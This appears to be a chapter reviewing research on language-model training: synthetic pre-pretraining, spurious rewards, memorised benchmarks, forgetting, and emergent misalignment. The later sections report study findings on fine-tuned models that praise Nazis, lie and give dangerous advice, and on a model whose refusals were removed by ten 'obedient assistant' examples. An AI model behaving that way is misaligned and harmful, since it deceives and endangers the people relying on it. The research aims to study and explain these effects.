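*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used cellular automata as the source dataset. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that changes in steps. One rule determines every cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbours.

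### From random rules to tokens

The grid had 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten states. The team generated each training sequence as follows:

1. Create a tiny neural network with random weights to serve as the rule. It takes in the states of a cell and its eight neighbours and gives the cell's next state. This network is never trained, and every sequence gets a new one.
2. Fill the grid with random states and apply the rule repeatedly, recording the grid each time.
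3. Compress the record with gzip, a common compression program, and discard it if it shrinks to half its size or less. This removes rules that produce static or repetitive grids.
4. Cut each grid into 36 squares of two by two cells and turn each square into one of 10,000 possible tokens. A square with the states 3, 0, 7 and 1 becomes token 3 + 0 × 10 + 7 × 100 + 1 × 1,000 = 1,703.
5. Put the tokens in order of time, with a marker at the start and end of each grid.

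The model learns to predict the next token, as it would with text. It cannot predict the first grid, which is random. Each later grid follows from the one before, but through a rule the model has never seen. To predict a square, the model has to find the same square in the previous grid, 38 tokens back, along with its neighbours, and work out from earlier changes what the rule does to such a pattern. Memorising old sequences doesn't help, because the next one has a different rule.

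After training the model on 164 million of these tokens, the team switched it to text. Text has a different vocabulary, so they replaced the embeddings, which turn tokens into activations, and the weights that turn activations into token probabilities. They kept the other weights and then trained the whole model.

### Comparison with other first stages

The table shows perplexity on held-out data for models with 1.6 billion parameters. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. A perplexity of 14 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens.

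| First stage (164 million tokens) | Web text | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.66 | 8.11 | 1.92 |
| Automata | 13.82 | 7.70 | 1.84 |
| Brackets | 14.36 | 7.91 | 1.85 |
| Web text from another collection | 14.69 | 8.14 | 1.89 |

A first stage of training on data from automata lowered perplexity by 4% to 6%. The reduction was also about 6% for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 98 billion tokens of educational web pages. Measured in tokens, that model was 1.6 times as fast to reach the final perplexity of a model trained without the first stage.

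A first stage of training on data from automata even beat one on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text, by about 5%. However, a separate first stage may be a poor way to use text. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* that resetting the optimiser between two stages of text training made the final model worse. They recommend training on both sets of text in one continuous run.

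The effect on reasoning was less clear. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32) rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. Models trained first on brackets reached 37.4%, which is not significantly different. On BigBench-Lite, a collection of reasoning tasks, training first on automata raised the score from 25.9% to 36.5% when the model had four attempts, but lowered it slightly when it had only one.

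### Locating the benefit by resetting weights

Lee and colleagues tested which weights were responsible for the benefit by resetting some of them to random values after the automata stage, then training on text or code as before. Resetting the attention weights hurt performance most on both text and code. Keeping the MLP weights gave worse results on web text than resetting them, but made little difference on code. The attention weights therefore seem to hold something that modeling text also requires, while the MLP weights hold patterns specific to automata.

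Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in *Procedural Pretraining*, where the source datasets came from simple algorithms, such as sorting a list or removing its duplicates. Keeping only the attention weights worked best for pure code, but keeping only the MLP weights worked best for ordinary text. Which weights are useful therefore depends on the source dataset as well as the target.

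Both teams checked whether the first stage merely gives the weights a better overall scale. Lee and colleagues started a 400-million-parameter model from random weights that matched only simple statistics of the automata-trained ones. Its final perplexity was 17.77, compared with 17.83 for an ordinary random start and 16.32 for the automata-trained weights. Jiang and colleagues shuffled the trained weights within each layer of tiny models that went on to learn algorithmic tasks, and accuracy fell sharply. Shuffling the symbols in the source sequences also removed the benefit.

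### Induction heads

Automata and text might both require a model to find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and repeat what came next. An attention head that does this, like the second head in the earlier "Dr Okafor" example, is called an induction head. Because it works by matching, it can handle pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training.

Lee and colleagues tested for the matching half of this behaviour. They gave each model a random sequence of automata tokens twice in a row. For every token in the second copy, they measured how strongly each head attended to the token that came after its match in the first copy. They then subtracted the head's attention to the same position when the second half was a different random sequence, so that a head that always attended a fixed distance back would score zero.

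About 22% of the heads in automata-trained models scored above the 99th percentile for untrained heads, 22 times as many as in untrained models.

This shows that automata training produces a mechanism useful for text, but not that the mechanism causes the gain. The team did not remove the induction heads to see whether the gain disappeared. Training on text also produces these heads, so automata training may simply make them form earlier.

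### Why code and web text benefit from different automata

The team also varied how far gzip could compress the automata sequences. Gzip replaces repeated strings with short references, so regular data shrink more. Web text benefited most from automata sequences that compressed to more than 50% of their original size, while code benefited most from those that compressed to 30–40%.

The target datasets differ in the same direction, with the web text compressing to 60–70% of its size and the code to 32%. Code repeats many short patterns under strict rules, so simpler automata may train more of the skills needed to predict it. Web text is less regular, and predicting it may depend more on varied, long-range patterns. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison covers only two targets, and compressibility is a crude measure of structure. The benefit also depended on the number of cell states.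 With two states it kept growing as the team added automata data, but with ten or fifteen it levelled off.

### Brackets before text

Earlier work used formal languages, which are sets of symbol strings defined by exact rules. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, got the best results from a language in which every opening bracket must eventually close but pairs may cross, as in ([{])}. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 30 million bracket tokens and then on web text. It needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to reach the same loss, 33% fewer than the 1.63 billion needed without the bracket training.

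In smaller models, training on random symbols made text prediction worse, and training on repeated strings (such as 123123) did not help. Imitation bracket data, which had the right frequencies for runs of up to three symbols but ignored the bracket rule, worked less well than real bracket data. As bracket training went on, its benefit shrank and it eventually became harmful.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether the model still used what it had learned from brackets. After bracket training, they identified a set of attention heads, half of the total, that could together predict brackets well. After text training, they switched off the other half. The model predicted text better with only the bracket heads than with only a random half or only the other half.

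*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on brackets prepares a model for the nested structure of grammar, using models with up to 7 billion parameters. The bracket stage did not reliably improve judgements of grammar, but it improved recall of a list from earlier in the text in all 12 combinations of model size and data mixture. In 3-billion-parameter models, a bracket stage raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 1.3 points, and an automata stage raised it by 1.2.

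Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the transferable skill is finding a specific earlier position. This would explain why training first on removing duplicates from a list lowered the average by 7.2 points, since that task requires knowing only whether a symbol has already appeared. Other results fit this conclusion less well. Removing duplicates was among the most useful tasks in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, and repeated strings did not help in Hu and colleagues' experiments, although copying also involves finding earlier positions.

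### Searching for useful programs

In *PRECOCIAL*, Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026) used a language model to search for source data rather than designing it by hand. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a program that generated strings of abstract symbols. They trained a very small transformer on the strings, then trained a copy of it on the target task. Claude saw the result and rewrote the program, and they kept the new version only if its target score at least matched the best so far. The search ran for ten rounds.

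To compare the programs fairly, the team used each one to train a new network for the same number of steps. On encyclopedia text, the programs from the search gave a perplexity of 5.28, compared with 5.47 for a hand-written program and 5.60 with no first stage. These models predict single bytes, so their perplexities are not comparable with those above. On one of two code datasets, the programs from the search did no better than no first stage. Across four text and code datasets, their average advantage over no first stage fell from 1.69 after 2,000 steps on the target data to 0.31 after 20,000.

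The team also ran searches for four puzzles and tested the resulting programs on the same text and code. The table gives the average perplexity over the four datasets and the share of each program's output that came from rules specific to its puzzle.

| Target of the search | Average perplexity on text and code | Puzzle-specific data |
|---|---|---|
| Each text or code dataset itself | 3.81 | – |
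| Blocksworld (restacking blocks) | 3.80 | 3.3% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) | 3.82 | 12.3% |
| 8-puzzle (sliding tiles) | 3.99 | 22.5% |
| Countdown (reaching a number by arithmetic) | 4.01 | 22.8% |
| No first stage | 4.35 | – |

The Blocksworld and Sokoban programs worked as well on text and code as programs designed for those datasets. The 8-puzzle and Countdown programs did worse, perhaps because more of their output was specific to the puzzle. But neither shortfall is statistically significant with only three runs per program, and a single code dataset accounts for more than half of each.

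Another Blocksworld search supports the idea that general patterns matter most. This time Claude could see only the programs and their scores, not the puzzle. It wrote no planning rules, but networks trained on its programs solved 19.6% of the test problems, compared with 21.6% when Claude could see the puzzle.

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the output of programs that a second model learned to write, and the first model's predictions of natural data improved. They argue that a model can learn general regularities from computation alone, but can learn facts about a particular world only from data about that world.

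### Stronger baselines

The size of these gains depends on how well the comparison model was set up. Stern and colleagues repeated the automata experiment with a 400-million-parameter model and found that automata data improved perplexity by 5.4%. They then reduced the standard deviation of the initial embeddings from 1 to 0.02. This change alone improved the model without automata by 9.0%, and automata data no longer made a measurable difference. The earlier check on weight statistics could not have revealed this, because it did not test other embedding scales. Stern and colleagues did not look for the best amount of automata data under the new setting, so a smaller benefit may remain.

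With well-chosen initial weights, training on brackets and automata still helped models that had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, provided that it was added to the text training. The benefit disappeared at 1 billion tokens. When both kinds of training shared a fixed computing budget, including symbols never led to better text prediction than spending the whole budget on text, even if that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens. An 881-million-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens in the longest runs gained nothing from either brackets or automata.

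Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, reproduced the original gain from bracket data, but it did not hold consistently across other languages, model sizes and tokenization methods.

Larger models may still benefit. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that brackets improved the benchmark average by 1.2 to 1.6 points after 100 billion tokens in 3-billion-parameter models, and by about 0.6 points over the course of training in a 7-billion-parameter model. But they used only one way of setting the initial weights, and even 100 billion tokens is far less than developers use for leading models.

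Stern and colleagues also found that models began to lose the ability to predict the symbols as soon as text training started. The part of that ability that helps with text may survive, since a model could forget the symbols themselves but keep a general matching mechanism. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the bracket heads remained useful after text training. Making symbols 5% of every batch preserved the ability to predict them, but text prediction was only slightly better than with a separate first stage, and the improvement was not significant for every source.

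## Effects of format, length and prompting that look like transfer

Training can change a model's benchmark score without changing its skill. It may change the form of the model's answers, as in the earlier example of film reviews and algebra, or the method the model uses to solve the problems. A model has gained a skill if it can now solve problems that it could not solve before under any reasonable prompt. If a better prompt would have produced the same answers before training, then training has only elicited a skill the model already had.

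### Answer length and default labels

*Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on nine datasets, using LoRA and 10,000 examples from each. The table shows accuracy (%) on three of its ten tests.

| Trained on | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Flipkart reviews | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 9.8 | 63.6 | 51.5 |
| Short arithmetic | 13.4 | 57.9 | 53.0 |
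| Code | 19.2 | 70.9 | 51.2 |
| Sentence inference (MNLI) | 9.3 | 5.9 | 53.5 |
| Toxicity | 12.7 | 83.9 | 51.0 |
| Amazon star ratings | 13.0 | 40.0 | 69.1 |
| Film reviews | 12.8 | 85.6 | 91.5 |
| Flipkart reviews | 14.6 | 92.7 | 77.2 |

In the dataset of reviews from the online shop Flipkart, 81.2% are positive, 13.9% negative and 4.9% neutral. A model that called every review positive would score about 81%, well above the starting model. The scores of 84% and 86% after training on toxicity data and film reviews may therefore come more from answering "positive" more often than from understanding reviews better. The 5.9% after MNLI is about what a model would get by calling every review neutral. "Neutral" is also one of MNLI's three labels, so the model may have kept using it. Amazon's star ratings are closest to Flipkart in topic, but they have five equally common labels, and training on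 them lowered the Flipkart score by 24 points.

To test the effect of label balance, the team raised the share of negative reviews in the Flipkart training data to 50%. Accuracy on film reviews fell from 77.2% to 57.8%, and the model called too many of them negative. Negative Flipkart reviews tend to be longer than positive ones, so the model may have learned to treat long reviews as negative. On toxicity, the balanced data scored 50.1%. The score for the original data is given as 39.1% in this comparison but 49.1% in the main matrix, so the gain from balancing could be 11 points or only 1.

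Answer length may explain why code helped more than arithmetic on GSM8K. GSM8K solutions take several lines, as code does, while the arithmetic dataset has very short answers. After models were trained on one kind of writing task, the length of their answers to another kind often shifted partway toward that of the training examples. This is only a correlation, and code may also teach something about working in steps.

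Format-neutral scoring can separate the effects of format, length and prompting from skill. It gives the starting model a few examples of the expected answer and enough room to finish, and it accepts any clear wording. It also averages accuracy over the classes, so a model that called every Flipkart review positive would score only 33%.

The study includes a partial check of this kind. The team tested Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller model, without fine-tuning but with two to five examples in each prompt. It beat the 3B starting model, which was given no examples, on nine of the ten tests. It scored 91.0% on Flipkart reviews, higher than any of the larger models trained on other datasets, and 14.1% on GSM8K, higher than most of the larger models trained on non-mathematical datasets.

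The team also applied principal component analysis to the matrix, which looks for a few underlying scales that account for most of the variation. Four components accounted for about 75% of it, and the team interpreted them as reasoning, sentiment, language understanding and arithmetic with large numbers. But the matrix had only 11 rows and 10 columns, and four components would account for around 80% of the variation in a matrix of random numbers that size. The 75% is therefore not evidence that four abilities underlie the matrix.

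### Rewards that carry no information

Reinforcement learning can raise mathematics scores even if the rewards have nothing to do with mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The model started at 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 percentage points, and rewarding answers at random added 21.4. Rewarding only answers that matched a chosen wrong answer added 24.1.

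Much of the gain came from the model writing Python code in more of its answers. Before training, it already did so in 65% of them, although it could not run the code. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Across the different rewards, 58% of the improvement came from problems where the model switched from ordinary language to code. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate with code, and 94% of its improvement came from problems where it stopped using code.

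Prompts could produce much of the same gain without training. When Shao and colleagues made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose to 64.4%. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, from the Spurious Rewards team, reports that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised the score by 19.4 points, nearly as much as training with random rewards did.

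They attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far each update can move a token's probability. Random rewards raise the probability as often as they lower it, so the changes cancel on average while it stays within about 20% of its value when the model wrote the answer. Outside that range, clipping blocks updates that would move it further away and allows those that bring it back. A token with a probability of 0.5 is therefore held between 0.4 and 0.6. But a token at 0.85 cannot rise by 20%, because that would put its probability above 1, so clipping only takes effect when the probability falls too far, and pushes it back up. This would strengthen habits that are already strong. When the team removed clipping, the consistent gain disappeared, and scores rose or fell by chance between runs.

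A simple way to check how general such a gain is is to test a second model family. In these experiments, random rewards nearly always failed to help Llama and OLMo 2 models. However, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report gains in Llama models too, and calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to be a useful signal. They suggest instead that random rewards do less damage in a more accurate model because it writes fewer wrong answers for them to reinforce.

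### Leaked test problems

Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly from the partial text. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none word for word and answered 2% correctly.

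Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in any pretraining data. Training on them with correct rewards produced steady gains, while random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable improvement. They conclude that random rewards had helped the model retrieve memorised answers. But the new problems were long calculations with fractions and powers, so they differed from MATH-500 in type as well as novelty. A habit that helps with word problems might not help with these calculations, even if no test problem had leaked.

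The starting model's score may also have been measured too low. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much better on MATH-500 without the official chat template, the standard markers placed around a user's message. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought the model up to the score it could already get without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning and found that most had underreported the starting models' scores. In several, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when the starting model was evaluated properly.

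In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that training with random rewards produced some gains on newly generated problems, so leakage can't explain all the gains from random rewards. They compared two versions of OLMo 2 7B, one saved at the end of its main pretraining and the other after 5 billion more tokens of selected, task-focused data. They trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. The effect of the same training data therefore depended on what the model had already learned.

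In another experiment, the team replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The best run exaggerates the effect of random rewards because it was selected by its test score, which depends on the correct answers. But the instruction clearly mattered, which is consistent with training having strengthened something the prompt elicited.

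*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning with imperfect rewards, treats the cause as an open question because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The revised version of *Spurious Rewards* warns that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect improvements in capability.

### Gaining a skill or eliciting it

Correct rewards may do more than elicit existing skills. On the new arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B eventually scored higher than the starting model's best of 16 attempts, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did not. This is some evidence that Qwen learned a new skill, although a different prompt might have improved the starting model's attempts.

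The distinction is partly one of degree, because a model may need anything from a hint to months of training before it can do a task. Mao and colleagues use "reachability" to mean the performance a model can attain with a given kind and amount of training. Two versions of OLMo 2 both started at 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic but differed greatly in reachability. When the team trained them by rewarding correct answers, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%.

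These results make the mathematics column in *When Domains Interact* harder to interpret. Training on logic problems raised a Qwen model's mathematics accuracy by 24 points, about as much as random rewards did in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training on the same logic problems with random rewards would show how much of the improvement came from rewarding correct answers.

### Abilities that disappear and return

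Training can also make an ability seem lost when the model has only stopped using it. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

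To see whether the facts remained, the team briefly retrained the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for the model saved after 150 steps and to 96% for the one saved at the end of training. The retraining did not mention the people in the test, so the model must have kept the facts about them. When the lowest layers were kept fixed during the new training, accuracy on the old questions was 44%, compared with 11% for ordinary fine-tuning.

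Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how facts can become inaccessible without being erased. As in the earlier account of fine-tuning and hallucinations, each fact in their simplified model has a key:

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

Here μ is a part that all keys share, e is specific to the fact, and α sets how much the keys share. The specific parts are nearly at right angles, so the dot product of two keys is about α. A training step of size η on new facts with average error signal δ moves the internal representation of every old fact by about −ηαδ. If all the new answers come from one group of words, this common shift favours that group for every question.

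Suppose the correct answer to an old question is Boston, with a logit of 5. Another old city has a logit of 3, and a city from the new group has 4. A shift that adds 3 to the new group's logits raises the new city to 7, above Boston. Boston still ranks above the other old city, so removing the shift would restore the correct answer.

In a small transformer, recall of the old facts collapsed and then partly recovered as the model learned the new ones, even though it never saw the old facts again. Each layer rescales its activations to a standard size, so a large shift shared across facts shrinks the part of the activations specific to each fact. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them too, and further training reduces it. But changes specific to each old fact continue to build up, causing a slower, lasting decline in recall of the old facts.

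The collapse also occurred in OLMo 2 1B. Removing the largest direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Training alone brought back old facts when the new facts were arbitrary, but not when the new facts concerned real products, whose names gave some clue to the manufacturer. This comparison used only one pretrained model, and the two sets of new facts also differed in other ways.

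An unused ability survives only for a limited time. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model on English and French, then continued with English alone. The model stopped writing French long before step 100, but could still relearn it almost immediately. After about 100 steps, its internal representations of French began to deteriorate, and relearning became much harder.

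Experiments with an artificial grammar suggest why the two changes happen at different speeds. At learning rate η, a consistent gradient moves a parameter by about ηt in t steps, while random fluctuations move it by about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η for a consistent gradient and 1/η² for random fluctuations. The measured times fitted this pattern. With a learning rate three times lower, the model took about three times as long to stop using the old rules but nine times as long to lose its representations of them. A low learning rate may therefore let a model learn a new task before it loses much of what it learned for the old one, which could help explain why it reduced forgetting in the experiments by Joshi and colleagues.

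Without changing the weights, researchers can vary the prompt to test whether a model has kept an ability but lost access to it. Palit and colleagues cite earlier work in which a different prompt restored abilities that models seemed to have lost through fine-tuning. If the ability doesn't return, the test is less conclusive, because the researchers may not have found the right prompt.

### Effects on the people who use a model

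A change in behaviour can do harm even if the model keeps the underlying ability. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that gave it the identity of a completely obedient assistant. Its score on a test of resistance to harmful requests fell from 100% to zero, which made it unsafe to use until it was retrained. Training on ten refusals restored the score to about 99%. This suggests that some effect of the original safety training remained, although a model without safety training might also learn to refuse from ten examples.

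Elicited gains are also real for anyone who uses the model with its default prompt. But a developer who can get the same gain from a better prompt has little reason to add the source dataset or to expect it to help a different model. Similarly, when a model seems to have lost an ability, a prompt or a few examples may restore it if the model has only stopped using it, but recovery may take much more of the original training data if the underlying representations have deteriorated.

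## How narrow training changes a model's general character

Fine-tuning a model on examples from one subject can change how it behaves on many others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code. The answers contained security flaws that the users had not requested and were not told about. In conversations unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The team called this emergent misalignment.

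### The insecure-code experiment

The test questions were open-ended, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a wider set of 48.

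*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) describes two control datasets from the original experiment. One paired the same requests with secure code. In the other, the user asked for the insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither made the model broadly misaligned. The effect therefore depended on both the insecure code and the user not having asked for it. The original team suggested that a well-meaning assistant could have written the same code for a class, so those examples gave no sign of bad intentions.

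In a later model, GPT-4.1, the stated purpose in the second control did not entirely prevent misalignment but confined it to prompts that resembled the training data. GPT-4.1 models trained on the security-class data gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but the rate rose to 7.1% when Dubiński and colleagues added text about preparing class materials for legitimate purposes. With the same text, models trained on secure code stayed near zero, and GPT-4o trained on the security-class data reached only 0.3%.

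### Why a narrow dataset could shift a general trait

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) gives the leading explanation. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text by many kinds of writers, including malicious and sarcastic ones, so it needs to represent a writer's general traits internally. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the traits that make such answers likely, because this lowers the loss on all the examples at once. But those traits also affect answers on other subjects. The paper calls a set of such traits a persona.

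A small calculation shows why the security class matters. Suppose a model's answers are a blend of two writers, a careful one with a weight of 0.99 and a reckless one with a weight of 0.01. Without being asked, the careful writer produces insecure code with probability 0.001 and the reckless writer with probability 0.5. By Bayes' rule, one insecure answer should raise the reckless writer's weight to

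(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.83

If the user requests insecure code for a class, both writers might supply it with the same probability, and the reckless writer's weight would stay at 0.01. Gradient descent favors a similar update, although it does not apply Bayes' rule. Giving the reckless writer more weight lowers the loss on every example of unrequested insecure code but does not change the loss on requested code.

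A model could also fit the data by changing only how it writes code, so the explanation holds only if the general change is easier to learn. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrower solution by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. No run fitted the training data as well as the others while being meaningfully better aligned on other subjects. This is modest support for the explanation, because the team used one dataset and varied only the schedule.

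Wang and colleagues found the effect outside code too. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers to questions they wrote on eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Incorrect answers on any of the subjects made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers to the same questions did not. Reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers had the same effect. Because a reward contains much less information than a written answer, the team suspect that training draws on something the model already represents.

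They found it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. A direction can track a property of the text, and researchers can add or remove it to change the model's behaviour. From 2.1 million directions, the team picked out ten that strongly affected misalignment. The one with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model's answers misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

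Different datasets activated different combinations of these directions, so a single "evil persona" is too simple a description. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control or violations of privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice were more likely to give harmful advice. The researchers selected the directions by looking at models that were already misaligned, so it is unclear whether they could have identified the directions beforehand.

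### Removing and adding the persona subspace

Nadaf identified the relevant directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model first wrote an answer under a neutral instruction, then read it twice, once after a description of the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the writer as careful. The answer was identical both times, so the difference in activations reflected what the model had been told about the writer.

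Repeating this with 12 questions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code) gave four main directions per domain. A set of directions like this spans a subspace. For two subspaces with k directions each, Nadaf measured overlap as

overlap = (1/k) Σ cos² θᵢ

where the θᵢ are the angles between the subspaces. It is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The average for pairs of domains was 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. Writing style overlapped even more across domains (0.80), but about 82% of the directions shared by the four personas lay outside those shared by the styles.

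To remove a subspace from the activations h, Nadaf subtracted the part of h that lies in it:

h′ = h − UUᵀh

The columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. If h is (3, 4) and the subspace is the first axis, h′ is (0, 4). The table shows the results of three interventions on the persona subspace.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it from activations throughout harmful fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% with no removal, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
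| Add it to the activations of the original model | Up to 45.4%, rising with the amount added | None with a random direction added |
| Remove it from the weight gradients during harmful fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% with no removal |

The same subspace, chosen in advance, was both needed for the misalignment to form and enough to produce it, so coincidence is a less likely explanation for either result. Each result alone would be easy to explain another way. Removing the subspace might prevent misalignment only because it disrupts training, and adding it might be only one of many ways to make a model misbehave, not the one that fine-tuning uses.

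The third result was that blocking weight updates along the subspace did not prevent misalignment, so training did not need to write to those directions directly. Weight changes elsewhere could still activate the subspace after their effects passed through later layers. Two datasets may therefore affect the same trait even if the weights they change overlap little, which matters for predicting interference. However, the comparison with filtering activations isn't exact, because the runs that filtered gradients trained fewer kinds of weight matrix.

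The most serious problem is that removing the subspace also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 1, its tendency to give bad advice in the training domain fell from 0.90 to 0. If the model never learned to give bad advice, it had no such behaviour to spread to other subjects. Nadaf suggests that reckless advice may itself be part of the persona, but the experiment cannot distinguish this from a general loss of the ability to play a bad character. Removing the subspace after fine-tuning eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, so a trained model may be able to produce the same behaviour in other ways.

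Nadaf also tested the first step of training, using the same reasoning as the first-order rule. The test measured the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one for each question. In 69% of 75 groups of questions, the first step on insecure code increased this difference more than the first step on the security-class version did. But the gap was only about 7% of the increase that both datasets caused. Relative to gradient length, ordinary chat data increased the difference even more than insecure code did.

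The original contrast between insecure-code and security-class models did not appear in the model's written answers. After full training, the insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the security-class models did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The evidence for a persona subspace in this model therefore comes mainly from fine-tuning on bad advice, which had large effects.

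If training examples act as evidence about the writer, the same amount of bad data should have a broader effect when it covers more subjects. Training on a mixture of bad data from four domains produced 26.9% misaligned answers, compared with 1.0% for a harmless mixture of the same size and variety. Single domains averaged 15.4%, but the difference between one domain and four was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Combining the domains raised the probability of misaligned answers more than expected from their separate effects. However, it also raised the probability of aligned answers, and the result changed sign when measured as the difference between the two probabilities.

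### Attention heads shared by several fine-tunes

If different datasets strengthen the same trait, the resulting models may use the same components to express it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) tested this with three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous recommendations for extreme sports.

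For each copy, they calculated the average difference in activations between misaligned and aligned answers to 50 questions. They then used activation patching, described earlier, to move the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned copy into the original model. They ranked the heads by how far this shifted the original model's activations in the misaligned direction. Three of the 368 heads ranked in the top five for all three copies.

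If the top fives were random, all three would share even one head only about once in a thousand attempts. But the copies started from the same weights, and some heads may respond strongly to almost any fine-tuning. A ranking for a harmless fine-tune would have helped to check for this, but Haseeb and Tahir did not report one.

Their next experiment was a better test of whether the heads matter. While each copy wrote its answers, they replaced the outputs of its top five heads with those from the original model. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

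| Fine-tuned on | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Extreme sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The chosen heads reduced misalignment more than any of the random sets did, without making the answers less coherent. The pair also exchanged the outputs of the three shared heads between copies and measured the result by the relative probability of fixed misaligned and aligned answers. On average, the outputs from another copy restored 59% to 119% of the effect of the copy's own heads, so the heads seem to function similarly in all three copies.

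Two controls suggest that the heads are not important for everything the model does. Replacing the same heads as in the medical copy barely changed the answer preferences of a model trained on good medical advice, and no copy's score on 30 mathematics questions changed by more than one. Both tests are small, and larger ones would help because Li and Subramani found that unrelated tasks often share components. The main experiment used only nine questions and one fine-tuning run per dataset. Replacing the heads also left substantial misalignment in the medical copy, so these heads are at most part of the circuit.

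### Similarity to the training data

The medical, financial and sports datasets all consist of advice to a user, so their shared components might reflect that format. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data, and that researchers can predict it from the original model without assuming a change of persona.

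They recorded the original model's activations on the training prompts and averaged them to get a central point c. For a test prompt with activations h, the distance was

distance = 1 − cos(h, c)

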